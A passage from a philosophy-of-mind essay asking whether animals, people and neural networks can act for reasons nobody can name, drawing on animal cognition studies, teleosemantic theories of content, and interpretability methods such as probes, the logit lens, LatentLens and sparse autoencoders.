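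In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), Hurley grants for the sake of argument that reasons for belief require concepts. She argues that it wouldn't follow that reasons for action do too, and she thinks reasons for action are more basic. An animal can have its own reasons if it can flexibly combine its ends with what it perceives about the means, and if it can make mistakes. It doesn't need to be able to apply an inference from one setting in any other, which is her mark of full conceptual ability. She describes such an animal as occupying an island of practical rationality.

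Experiments on rats show how one might look for this. A rat will keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even if approaching makes the experimenter withhold the food, but it will press a lever less once pressing no longer brings food. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson concluded that lever pressing can be an intentional action and that this kind of approach is not. The contrast is a laboratory version of the fourth condition, though another result complicates it. When researchers made sugar unattractive by associating it with nausea, approach declined at once, but lever pressing declined only after the rats had encountered the sugar again. A rat can therefore register quickly that an act has stopped working without being as quick to register that its result is no longer worth having.

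Hurley's most striking example is a chimpanzee called Sheba, who could point to either of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the larger pile and so kept getting the smaller one. Sarah Boysen, who ran the experiment, then replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had already learned. Without further training, Sheba began to choose the smaller numeral, but when the sweets came back she pointed to the larger pile again. Hurley thinks the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that the sweets did not. One alternative is that Sheba had the reason all along but could not stop herself reaching for the larger pile. In a later version with one dish of sweets and one numeral, three of five chimpanzees did as well as with two numerals. Hurley reads this as favouring her account, because on the alternative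 the sweets should have been even harder to resist when the other option was only a numeral.

Sheba's case is also some evidence for the other side, because having a symbol changed what she could act on. But it doesn't follow that an agent needs a symbol for everything it acts on, and the rats had none for the lever.

It is harder to show that an animal can make a mistake. The lecture note *Donald Davidson* describes a male wasp that mates with an orchid whose lip resembles a female wasp. The wasp failed if it was trying to produce offspring and succeeded if it was only trying to copulate, but for the wasp there is no difference between the two. Hurley recognises a similar problem with a thermostat, which adjusts what it does to reach a target. Nothing about the thermostat alone determines whether it has missed one target or hit another. She answers that animals are more complex and that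 evolution has given their states functions, which set a standard they can fall short of. She admits that this is not conclusive, but adds, fairly, that the problem of saying which rule someone is following also arises for people with concepts and language, so it gives no special reason to deny reasons to animals.

In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees that there is a wide range of cases between creatures of habit and full intentional agents, but doubts that everyday talk of beliefs and intentions is the right way to describe them. If he is right, it may be better to ask what the rat's behaviour was sensitive to than whether the rat acted for a reason. We can ask what a neural network's behaviour is sensitive to without deciding whether the network is an agent.

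Hans-Johann Glock reaches Hurley's conclusion with a different argument in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019). He takes reasons to be objective conditions in the world and separates the ability to act for them from the capacity to reflect on them. On this view, the presence of food can be an animal's reason even if the animal never considers whether it is a good one. In *Practical Animal Reasoning* (2021), Niederl describes an opposing view that a creature must conceive of its reasons as reasons, and needs some language to do so. He argues that animals can meet even this requirement by Glock's own criteria for having a concept.

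Hurley and Glock make a good case that an agent doesn't need words of its own to act for a reason. This counts against the own-label version of the nameability requirement, but much less against the existing-word version, because the experimenters had words for everything the rats and Sheba responded to.

Hurley denies that the mechanism behind a reason has to mirror the way we describe the reason. If the networks in a brain turned out to be a reliable but uninterpretable "bowl of spaghetti", she says, that alone would not threaten rationality. Failing to find a word for a vector therefore doesn't show that the system lacks a reason, though other evidence could. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the models produce, but they find the evidence inconclusive on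 whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires. A model might therefore meet all four conditions for a particular answer while it remained unclear whether there was an agent who had the reason.

### Patient D.F.

The patient D.F. could act on information that she could not report. In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the lateral occipital cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, on both sides of her brain. According to *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, she has trouble telling shapes and orientations apart but perceives colour and texture normally.

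*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes a test in which researchers showed her a large slot in an upright disc, set at random angles. Her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one, but she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot when asked. Video showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as she began to reach. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, found the same contrast when she reached for objects whose size and shape she could not perceive.

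D.F. could act on the slot's angle but could not describe it, and vocabulary was not the problem. The angle is easy to name, since "upright" or "tilted to the left" would do. She also failed when the researchers asked her to match the angle by turning a hand-held plaque without reaching, which requires no speech, so the information was unavailable for matching as well as for describing. Her case shows that a person may be unable to report a property even when it has a name.

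It is odd to call the slot's angle D.F.'s reason for turning her wrist, even though the four conditions seem to hold. Something in her brain represented the angle and systematically produced the turn, and a different angle would have produced a different turn. Hurley's account helps to explain why it is odd. On that account, an agent's own information should be available for more than one end, and D.F. could use the angle to guide a reaching movement but not to match a plaque or answer a question. According to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, she also grasped objects well but was poor at choosing the part to hold for using them. Her reason for reaching was that someone had asked her to post the card. The state that tracked the angle looks more like part of the machinery that carried out her intention, comparable to the zero-crossings in early vision.

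Milner and Goodale explained the contrast by proposing two visual systems, a ventral stream that builds what people consciously see and a dorsal stream that controls actions such as grasping (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale 2014, *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*). The two streams may be less separate than D.F.'s performance at the slot suggests. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that her reaching and grasping are impaired when targets lie away from the centre of her gaze. They consider whether such movements need the ventral stream or whether the cause is her additional damage in the parietal cortex, which belongs to the dorsal stream. Under either explanation, the contrast between her reports and her posting remains, and the argument here depends only on that contrast.

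The four conditions are therefore too weak to test whose reason something is. The test should also require that the agent can use the consideration for more than one purpose. This is different from requiring a word for it, though the two often go together in people because words are very effective at making information available for many purposes.

### Reasons people can't give, or get wrong

Some people have all the words they need and still misdescribe what moves them. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, which Huck believes is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and blames his own weakness. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck still acts for a good moral reason. Through their time together on the raft, he has come to see Jim as a person, and he responds to that even though it has no place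 in the moral views he has learned.

Jonathan Bennett had read the episode differently in 1974, as a struggle between bad moral principles and sympathy, in which Huck has arguments only for turning Jim in and only feelings against it. Arpaly in effect replies that a feeling can be a response to a reason. The fourth condition suggests a test. If Huck was responding to Jim, his conduct should vary with what he knows of Jim, whereas if he merely found confrontation unpleasant, he would have shielded a runaway he cared nothing about just as readily. We can't run this test on a character in a novel, but Arpaly's reading fits the way Huck's reluctance grows with their friendship.

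Huck's case shows that someone can act for a reason while sincerely denying that it is one. Huck could still have said "Jim is my friend"; he just did not think that this could justify anything. So his case does not establish that someone can act for a reason that is impossible to put into words.

The opposite failure, in which someone states a reason that did not cause their action, is also common. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The further right a pair was, the more shoppers chose it, with shares of 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right. When asked to explain their choice, none of the shoppers mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often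 explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would plausibly cause it, and not by observing what did.

This result doesn't by itself show that the shoppers got their reasons wrong. Position explains their choices, but nobody would treat it as a point in a stocking's favour. The last pair's position might have led a shopper to think its knit was finer, and she might then have chosen it for its knit. Position would then be an explanatory reason she didn't know about, and the knit would be a motivating reason she reported correctly, even though the difference in knit was imaginary. Or she might have chosen first and thought of the knit only when someone asked. In that case her stated reason fails the second condition, because it came too late to produce her choice. We can't tell from the percentages or her sincerity which of these happened.

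A fluent answer to "why?" is evidence of a reason, but it has to be checked like any other evidence. So does the reasoning a model writes out before it picks a letter. If that reasoning mentions the pedal, it shows that the model can produce the word. To find out whether the model acted on the pedal, we have to change the pedal and see what happens to the letter.

### What people are owed

None of these cases affects one strong argument for requiring reasons that can be put into words. Institutions use automated systems to decide who gets a loan or a contract, and a person harmed by such a decision has a claim to know why. If she can't understand the reason, she can't point out that the data are wrong or that the consideration is unfair. On this argument, basing a decision on something nobody can put into words treats her as having no standing to challenge it.

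The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of automated decisions in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The Court connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest the decision.

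This is a good reason to demand an explanation in words, but the duty to give one falls on the company, which can fail in that duty no matter what its system acted on. Consider a loan officer who has come, without noticing, to turn down applicants with a certain manner of speaking. He can't explain his refusals, and he wrongs the people he refuses. The complaint against him makes sense only because their manner of speaking did affect his decisions. If a consideration that nobody could state couldn't be a basis for a decision, his applicants would have less to complain of.

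The Court's wording depends on the same distinction. An explanation of the principles *actually applied* can be false, so there must be a fact about what the system did that the explanation has to match. If a company gave customers a clear, contestable explanation that cited their income when their scores actually depended on their postcodes, it would meet only the demand for intelligibility.

The explanation also doesn't need to name each internal state. A statement that a higher income would have changed the result mentions only an input and an outcome, and it can be true whatever the vectors in between represent. Even this kind of explanation may be impossible for some systems, if the score depends on a pattern in the data that no one can describe to a customer. The argument from accountability then supports forbidding the company to use the system for that purpose, but it doesn't show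 that the system's decision had no basis.

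## What gives a representation its content if not a name

We can ask whether a nameless vector inside a network was the model's reason for an answer only if the vector represents something definite. It may seem that it can't, because it varies with many features of the input at once. Perhaps it is about the bicycle joint only because a researcher calls it "the joint vector".

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that most of the main philosophical theories of content rely on information, use, or both. Names do not give a representation its content in any of the main theories. In a theory based on information, a state's content depends on what usually causes the state, so a neuron represents edges at a certain angle if it fires mostly when such edges are present. In a theory based on use, content depends on the state's effects, so a vector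 represents cats if boosting it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Chalmers reports that information seems to work better for perception and use for abstract matters such as addition or democracy, though use often leaves the content indeterminate.

### Content from function

The information a state carries is not enough to determine what it represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why using the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. The state also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, and in bad light a horse may cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content seems to be "dog, or horse in bad light", and then a person who takes a horse for a dog in bad light has made no mistake.

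Landau and Keren describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that bigger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is looking for. Other researchers had reported that the internal states of different models become more similar as the models improve. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for chance matches, much of that similarity disappeared.

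Ruth Millikan's answer, from 1984, ties content to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. A representation gets its content in a similar way:

1. A state carries information about some condition.
2. A later process uses the state to guide behaviour, and the behaviour tends to succeed when the condition holds.
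3. Because of those successes, evolution, learning or training preserves the state and the process that uses it.
4. The state therefore represents that condition, and misrepresents when it occurs without it.

These steps require a history, but not a word for the condition. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a man. On Millikan's original view, the copy's brain states represent nothing because he has no past. On Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, as Landau and Keren describe it, his states also represent nothing at first, but they can acquire content as he learns from feedback. If learning and design can give states content as evolution does, the states of artificial networks can have content too.

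### The unnamed joint

Suppose engineers train a model on thousands of pairs of bicycle photographs. The model has to match a spot marked REF in one photograph to one of several lettered spots in the other, and the engineers tell it only whether it chose the right letter. No caption or answer mentions the unnamed joint at the front of the frame. During training, some pattern of activation starts to occur mostly when a marked spot lies on that joint. Later layers use the pattern to compare REF with the lettered spots, which leads to the right letter when REF is on the joint. Training strengthens whatever produced right letters, so the pattern and its use persist. On the functional account, the pattern now represents the joint.

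The pattern can also be wrong. A shadow might produce it when the spot is on the rear joint, near the saddle. The pattern's successes with the front joint help explain why it persisted, but the shadowed cases don't, because they led to wrong letters during training. If the pattern represented whatever caused it, its content would be "front joint, or rear joint in shadow", and the shadowed cases would not be errors.

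A representation need not be located in a single neuron. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, argues that a deep network's representations are patterns spread across a layer, because training has shaped those patterns to get from input to output. A researcher who finds no "joint neuron" therefore hasn't shown that the network fails to represent the joint.

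Ordinary VLMs have a messier history than this, since their encoders typically learned from captions that seldom mention the joint. Millikan's theory can handle new cases, which she illustrates with a chameleon. When a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has sat on before, the pattern on its skin is new, but the mechanism behind it evolved to match whatever the animal is sitting on, so the pattern has the function of matching this background. Similarly, if training selected an encoder for registering local shape in general, its vector for the joint could have a definite content even if joints had played no special part in training. How specific that content is would depend on what training selected the encoder to register, which has to be determined for each model.

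*Representation in large language models* objects to tying representation to success. Someone who orients a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map of Toronto. The paper requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. This is a fair objection to requiring success each time a state is used. It has less force if past success fixed the content, because misreading a map doesn't change its history. A model could even learn to represent the joint by being rewarded for avoiding the matching spot, since it would still have to find the joint to avoid it.

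### Grounding vectors in the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a theory of this kind to language models. Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a classical AI program could mean anything beyond what people read into them. The same question arises for a language model's vectors, since a model that has only received text might have states that are about words rather than about dogs or rainstorms.

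They answer that text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it live in that world. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. For selection, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. An answer's accuracy depends on how the world is, so if a state persists because it helps produce accurate answers, it persists because of the information it carries about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, and these states affect its predictions.

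On this view, receiving pictures isn't enough to give a model referential grounding. If success in training never depended on anything beyond the image, a VLM's vectors might represent only patterns of pixels. The vector for the joint is about a part of a bicycle only if something in the model's training depended on bicycles. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case for this kind of grounding is stronger for newer vision-language-action models, which control robots, since some of their states persist because they help choose actions that have the right effect on the world. A physical effect can be right or wrong even if nobody has a word for it.

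In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases a human judges the success. The account does allow very simple systems to have states with content. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly accept this, since they hold that a system can have such states without having a mind or understanding language. Kryszak's point about human judges matters more for naming, because it suggests that people set the standard of success. But people can judge success without having a word for what they are judging. Someone marking the bicycle test, for example, only has to see that two spots are in the same place.

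### A neuron as a reason for a proposition

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) mathematically defines how strongly a neuron supports a claim about the input. In this theory, the neuron is a reason for a proposition, such as that an image shows a 3.

They start with a finite set W of situations, which they call possible worlds and which in practice are sample inputs. A proposition is any set of these worlds, namely those in which it is true. Let r(w) be the neuron's activation in world w, and let b(w) be the probability of w beforehand. Taking the neuron into account changes the probability of a proposition A from b(A) to

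b\*(A) = [sum of e^r(w) × b(w) over the worlds in A] ÷ [the same sum over all of W].

The strength of the neuron's support for A is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A have changed:

D(A) = ½ ln { [b\*(A) ÷ b\*(not A)] ÷ [b(A) ÷ b(not A)] }.

A positive result means that the neuron supports A, and a negative one means that it counts against A. For example, take four worlds, each with a prior probability of one quarter:

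| World | Marked spot | Bicycle | Activation r | e^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint | Red | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Joint | Blue | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | Pedal | Red | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Pedal | Blue | −1 | 0.37 |

The last column adds up to 11.48, and the two worlds where the spot is on the joint contribute 10.11 of that. The probability that the spot is on the joint therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the odds rise from 1 to 7.39. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron supports "the spot is on the joint" with strength 1. The same calculation gives a strength of 0.5 for "the bicycle is red".

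The propositions don't need names, and the words in the table are there only for the reader. The calculation uses only the set containing worlds 1 and 2, and it would give the same result if no language had a word for anything in those pictures. Four worlds give sixteen propositions. Hornischer and Leitgeb's sample of 1,024 images of handwritten digits gives 2^1,024, and people have names for almost none of them. Hornischer and Leitgeb do choose named propositions to test, such as that an image shows a 3 or that a film review is positive, because they want an interpretation people can understand.

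The example also shows that strength of support doesn't settle what a neuron represents. "The spot is on the joint or the bicycle is red" is true in worlds 1, 2 and 3, and the neuron supports it with strength 1.15, more than it supports "the spot is on the joint" alone, so Fodor's disjunction problem arises again. Hornischer and Leitgeb offer a simpler reading, on which a neuron represents the set of worlds where its activation is positive, which here picks out worlds 1 and 2. But the result still depends on which worlds the researcher includes in W. If the joint pictures were the only ones taken outdoors, "joint" and "outdoors" would be the same proposition.

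By this definition, a neuron can support a proposition even if nothing later in the network uses it, so Hornischer and Leitgeb test separately whether the network does. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly supported a given digit and reversed their activations on images of other digits. For seven of the ten digits, this changed the answer to the intended digit about 60 per cent of the time. In a small language model that classifies film reviews, altering ten positions in the last layer changed correct answers of "positive" to "negative" in 97.9 per cent of cases. The digit result is better evidence about content despite the lower figure, because the intervention had to produce one particular wrong answer out of nine.

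Calling the neuron a reason means that its activation is evidence someone could use to update her beliefs about the input. The interventions show that the network's output also depends on that activation. These two facts alone do not make what the activation represents the network's motivating reason.

### Looking inside and looking outside

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that researchers who search a network's activations for its content are mostly looking in the wrong place. They imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her every number in the network, but she can't learn from them why "550" is an assessment of her credit. By contrast, if a short program tests for prime numbers by trying every possible divisor, a reader can see from its code why its output is about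 being prime.

Cappelen and Dever hold that the content of a neural network's representations depends largely on the environment and on society, including how people trained the network and what they use it for. They compare content with the value of money, which nobody could discover by examining a banknote's fibres under a microscope. They allow that internal states may help determine content, but deny that anyone can find that content by looking only at those states.

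This view overlaps with the functional account. Millikan and Shea would also agree that two networks with identical numbers could differ in content, since content can depend on training history, which isn't visible in the activations. Cappelen and Dever borrow from functional theories to explain how a system can say something *of* Lucie. They apply their approach to explicit outputs and leave the content of internal states for later work. Their approach can explain why "C" in the bicycle test means that spot C matches REF, since people set up the test that way, but it does not yet explain what a vector in a middle layer represents.

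They also describe a case that seems to threaten any ordinary description of such a vector. A network trained to detect stop signs must be responding to some structural property of photographs, which they call S and which may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. Changes too small for people to see can make the network misclassify a photograph, which suggests that a photograph can have S without showing a stop sign, or the reverse. They raise this as an objection to treating the network's output simply as reliable evidence and ignoring the question of its content.

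The functional account suggests that the network may represent stop signs *by means of* S. The representation persisted through training because it used S to give the right answers about stop signs. Similarly, a person who recognises a friend by facial features she couldn't list is still recognising her friend. The example also shows that naming a property doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the network. Cappelen and Dever joke that they have made this property expressible in English by calling it S.

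### Attitudes to propositions

Chalmers is more hopeful about what people can learn from inside a network, as long as they look for more than concepts. Researchers who find active representations of *kill* and *humans* in a system still don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether it treats what it represents as a goal or only as a supposition. He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which describes a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as what it treats as true and what it aims at. The long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes over time. A simple entry might record that a chess program assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square.

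Chalmers allows the log to include propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and suggests new notation for them. He also counts map-like states, such as a mouse's sense of where places are, as attitudes in a generalised sense. A log entry for the bicycle test could combine the words "judges, with probability 0.8, that spot C is the same part as REF" with a photograph on which the part is marked.

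The generalised attitudes don't require a mind either, so on Chalmers's view even a thermostat can have a goal. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means that a log entry would not establish that the system had a reason in the sense that a person does. Chalmers grants that content may depend on a system's surroundings. He would either include facts about those surroundings when interpreting the system or use a kind of content that depends only on its internal states. He admits that no broad and reliable method of thought logging exists yet.

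### Doubts about representation in deep networks

Some philosophers think that claims about representation in neural networks go beyond the evidence. *Representation in large language models* cites William Ramsey's complaint that researchers will call almost anything between a network's input and output a representation, which makes the word nearly meaningless. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that activations represent in the loose sense of having identifiable effects on behaviour, but doubts that the parts of a network correspond to particular aspects of what it models.

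Duede argues that deep networks, as far as anyone can tell, are more like a lattice gas than a simple regression equation. Nearly every term in such an equation stands for something measurable. A lattice gas is a grid of points that physicists once used to simulate fluid flow, and most of its parts correspond to nothing in a real fluid, although the overall pattern of flow comes out right. If Duede is right, a network could match joints very well without any vector or group of vectors standing for the joint.

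Duede's argument is about what the evidence available in 2023 justified as a general belief, so researchers can answer it case by case with experiments on particular networks. According to Landau and Keren, they would have to identify the vehicle, show what it causes inside the model, and show how it contributes to success and failure at a task. Hornischer and Leitgeb's digit experiment provides some of this evidence. Neither Duede's doubts nor these requirements favour nameable contents, since a vector labelled "pedal" needs the same evidence as a vector for the joint.

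### When several contents fit the same history

A well-known difficulty for the functional account is that a state's function can fit more than one content. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its surroundings are mostly flies. The state that triggers its tongue might represent flies, food, or small, dark, moving things, and its ancestors' success is consistent with all three. Millikan favours food, because the rest of the frog needs food for the snap to do any good. Karen Neander, another defender of functional theories, favours small, dark, moving things, because those are what the frog's visual system can detect.

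The joint raises the same difficulty. If every bicycle in training had a badge just below the joint, the model might represent the joint, the place above the badge, or a certain arrangement of edges, and any of these would have led to the right letters. Someone who labels the representation "joint" is choosing one of several possible contents, perhaps because people who ride and repair bicycles divide them into parts that way.

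Researchers can narrow the choice by removing the badge or bending the frame and seeing which change affects the letter. If removing the badge doesn't change the letter, that is good evidence that later layers don't use information about the badge. *Representation in large language models* makes a similar point about the map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink for someone who only uses it to find her way, because nothing she does with it depends on that information. These tests involve changing pictures and observing behaviour, so an experimenter can apply them to a part she has no word for.

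A model's behaviour probably won't narrow the possible descriptions of what a state represents to one. "The joint" and "the place where those two tubes meet" pick out the same spot on every ordinary bicycle, so the model's behaviour might never distinguish them. The same problem arises for states we can name. A state that led to right answers about pedals might represent pedals or flat blocks at the ends of cranks, though we tend not to notice this because we have the word "pedal" ready. If a state had definite content only when one description beat all its rivals, very few nameable states would have it either. Indeterminacy is therefore a reason to be modest about content in general, and it doesn't support requiring that representations be nameable.

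Words can still affect content through training. A model trained on captions succeeds partly by using "pedal" as people do, which includes applying it to odd pedals and withholding it from footrests that look like pedals. Captions can therefore help training distinguish contents that pictures alone might not. The joint has no word whose use could be corrected, so the model's state for it may well end up less definite. If so, the word "pedal" helped make the content of the pedal state more definite, but other feedback that separated the same cases could have done the same.

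Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing among theories of content for AI by asking which would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. On that principle, human interests help determine which theory is correct. People can gain knowledge by learning new categories as well as by applying old ones, so the principle doesn't necessarily favor contents they can already state. But it does make it harder to claim that a model's content is independent of its interpreters.

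### The content and the report

A sentence can seem to fit a representation's content and still misreport it. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the change affected more than one stock phrase. But prompts such as "Rome has a tower called" did not lead it to mention the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would normally be able to get from the tower to Rome and from Rome to the tower. The natural English report of the altered state, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", therefore overstates what the model represented.

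Describing the bicycle state as "the joint between the head tube and the top tube" could go wrong in the same way. Under the conceptual constraint, this description misstates the content if the model can find the place again but has no concept of a tube. It also leaves something out if the state distinguishes kinds of joint that the phrase does not. Researchers could avoid some of these errors by reporting the content with a set of pictures, marked to show which spots the model treats alike and which it treats differently. Such a report would still be incomplete, because any finite set of pictures fits more than one rule, but it would not depend on English having a word for the place.

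## How labels are attached to representations and what they leave out

Researchers usually prefer a word to a set of marked pictures for describing what a vector represents, because a word is easier to remember, search for and argue about. Network Dissection (2017) compared the image regions where a neuron was active with regions that people had outlined and labelled, and gave the neuron the label whose regions overlapped most with its own. TCAV (2018) used examples of a concept such as stripes to find a direction in a network's activations, then measured how strongly moving in that direction affected the score for a class such as "zebra". Both methods start from a concept that a person has already chosen, so neither would find the unnamed bicycle joint unless somebody had outlined it or collected pictures of it.

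### Training a probe on labelled examples

A probe is a small readout that a researcher trains on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. To find out whether the activations carry information about pedals, she collects image patches, marks each one 1 if it shows a pedal and 0 if it doesn't, and records the model's activation vector h for each patch. A linear probe multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

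p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for pedals and close to 0 for everything else. If the probe also does well on patches she kept out of training, the information is decodable, meaning a simple readout can recover it.

One difficulty is that the probe learns too, and a flexible probe can get a good score by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which deals with probes that classify words in sentences, for instance as nouns or verbs. In a control task, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang then defined

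selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe and a small neural network recognised parts of speech about equally well, but the neural network did much better on the control task, so its success with parts of speech was weaker evidence about the model. One could run a similar control for the pedal probe by giving each bicycle in the collection a random label and testing the probe on other photographs of the same bicycles.

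Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in the model's activations. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. A probe may also use activations that can't influence the model's own answer.

Probes need labelled examples, but the labels don't have to be words. A researcher could point to a visual feature that has no name in a few hundred photographs and train a probe to separate "this" from "not this". A probe can therefore test for something unnamed as long as a person can pick it out, but it can't discover a category that nobody has thought to mark.

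### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training and no labelled examples. A language model gets its probabilities for the next token from one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, which a matrix W computes from the last activation. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation h from an earlier layer,

scores = W h,

and takes the top-scoring tokens as a description of h. A close relative, the embedding lens, compares h with the vectors that represent the vocabulary at the model's input.

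*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) treats both lenses as versions of one procedure, which scores how similar h is to the reference vector of each candidate description and returns the descriptions with the highest scores. The two lenses share some limits. Their candidates are single tokens, which are often only pieces of words, so a joint with no token of its own can only get the token of something else. Their reference vectors also come from the very beginning or the very end of the network, whichever layer h comes from.

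The method that Krojer and colleagues propose, LatentLens, changes the reference vectors:

1. Run a large collection of sentences through the language model.
2. Store the vector for each word in its sentence, at several layers. The vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" reflects the tower and the gold as well as the clocks.
3. Compare the vector for an image patch with all the stored vectors, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.
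4. Return the words with the most similar vectors, along with their sentences.

### When the reading method is at fault

To compare the methods, Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs from three language models and three vision encoders, training only the connector, the small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors for the language model. They also tested six existing VLMs. For LatentLens, they stored vectors from about three million image captions. They then showed GPT-5 images with one patch outlined, along with the top five words from each method, and asked it to judge whether any of the words fitted. Its judgments agreed fairly well with people's on 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68).

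Averaged over all fifteen models and all the layers studied, the logit lens produced a fitting word for 24 per cent of patches, the embedding lens for 32 per cent and LatentLens for 68 per cent. All three methods were applied to the same vectors, so in many cases a missing label was due to the method. Someone who used only the logit lens might have wrongly concluded that most visual tokens represent nothing people have words for.

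Two results help to explain the fault. In the nine models the researchers built, the logit lens labelled fewer than a quarter of patches in the early layers, and in most of those models it did much better near the output, where its reference vectors come from. In pictures that contain printed words, the logit lens returned "potato" on a patch where LatentLens returned "couch". "Potato" is a good guess at the next word but does not describe what the patch shows. The matrix W is there to predict the next word, and the researchers trained their connectors only to reduce errors in the caption, so nothing in that training required the vector at an image position to resemble the output word for its contents.

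The number of candidates seems to matter less. In three of the models, cutting the stored vectors to a hundredth of the full set lowered the share of labelled patches from 71.6 to 67.3 per cent, and cutting them to a thousandth lowered it to 58.4 per cent.

The judge behind the 68 per cent figure accepted words for things visible in the patch, for related ideas, and for things elsewhere in the image, so the figure doesn't show that two thirds of patches have an exact name. For example, "bicycle" would pass as a label for the joint, though it doesn't identify which part of the bicycle the patch shows. The comparison between the three methods still stands because the same rule applied to all of them. LatentLens also labelled only 33 to 35 per cent of patches in two of the larger existing models. Krojer and colleagues add that their caption collection may have influenced the judgements, and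 that they did not study whether the labelled content affects a model's answers.

Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens to look for names in their models' representations of shapes and faces, so a missing name there could have the same cause.

### Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder

The vector for a patch usually carries information about many things at once, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network, which rewrites an activation x as a list of feature strengths z and then rebuilds x from the list:

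z = σ(W_enc(x − b)), and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The function σ sets most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for any input. Training makes the rebuilt x̂ as close as possible to x. Each feature has its own vector d, which it adds to x̂ when active.

Nothing in this training requires a label, so a sparse autoencoder can find a regularity that nobody has named. Researchers add the words afterwards. If the activations come from CLIP, whose image encoder and text encoder share one space, the standard rule gives each feature the nearest word. With T(v) for the text encoder's vector for a word v, the label is

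the word v in the vocabulary with the highest cos(d, T(v)).

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A feature is active mostly on the unnamed bicycle joint, and the vocabulary has five words:

| Candidate word | Similarity to the feature (invented) |
|---|---|
| handlebar | 0.27 |
| bicycle | 0.25 |
| hinge | 0.21 |
| pedal | 0.14 |
| saddle | 0.12 |

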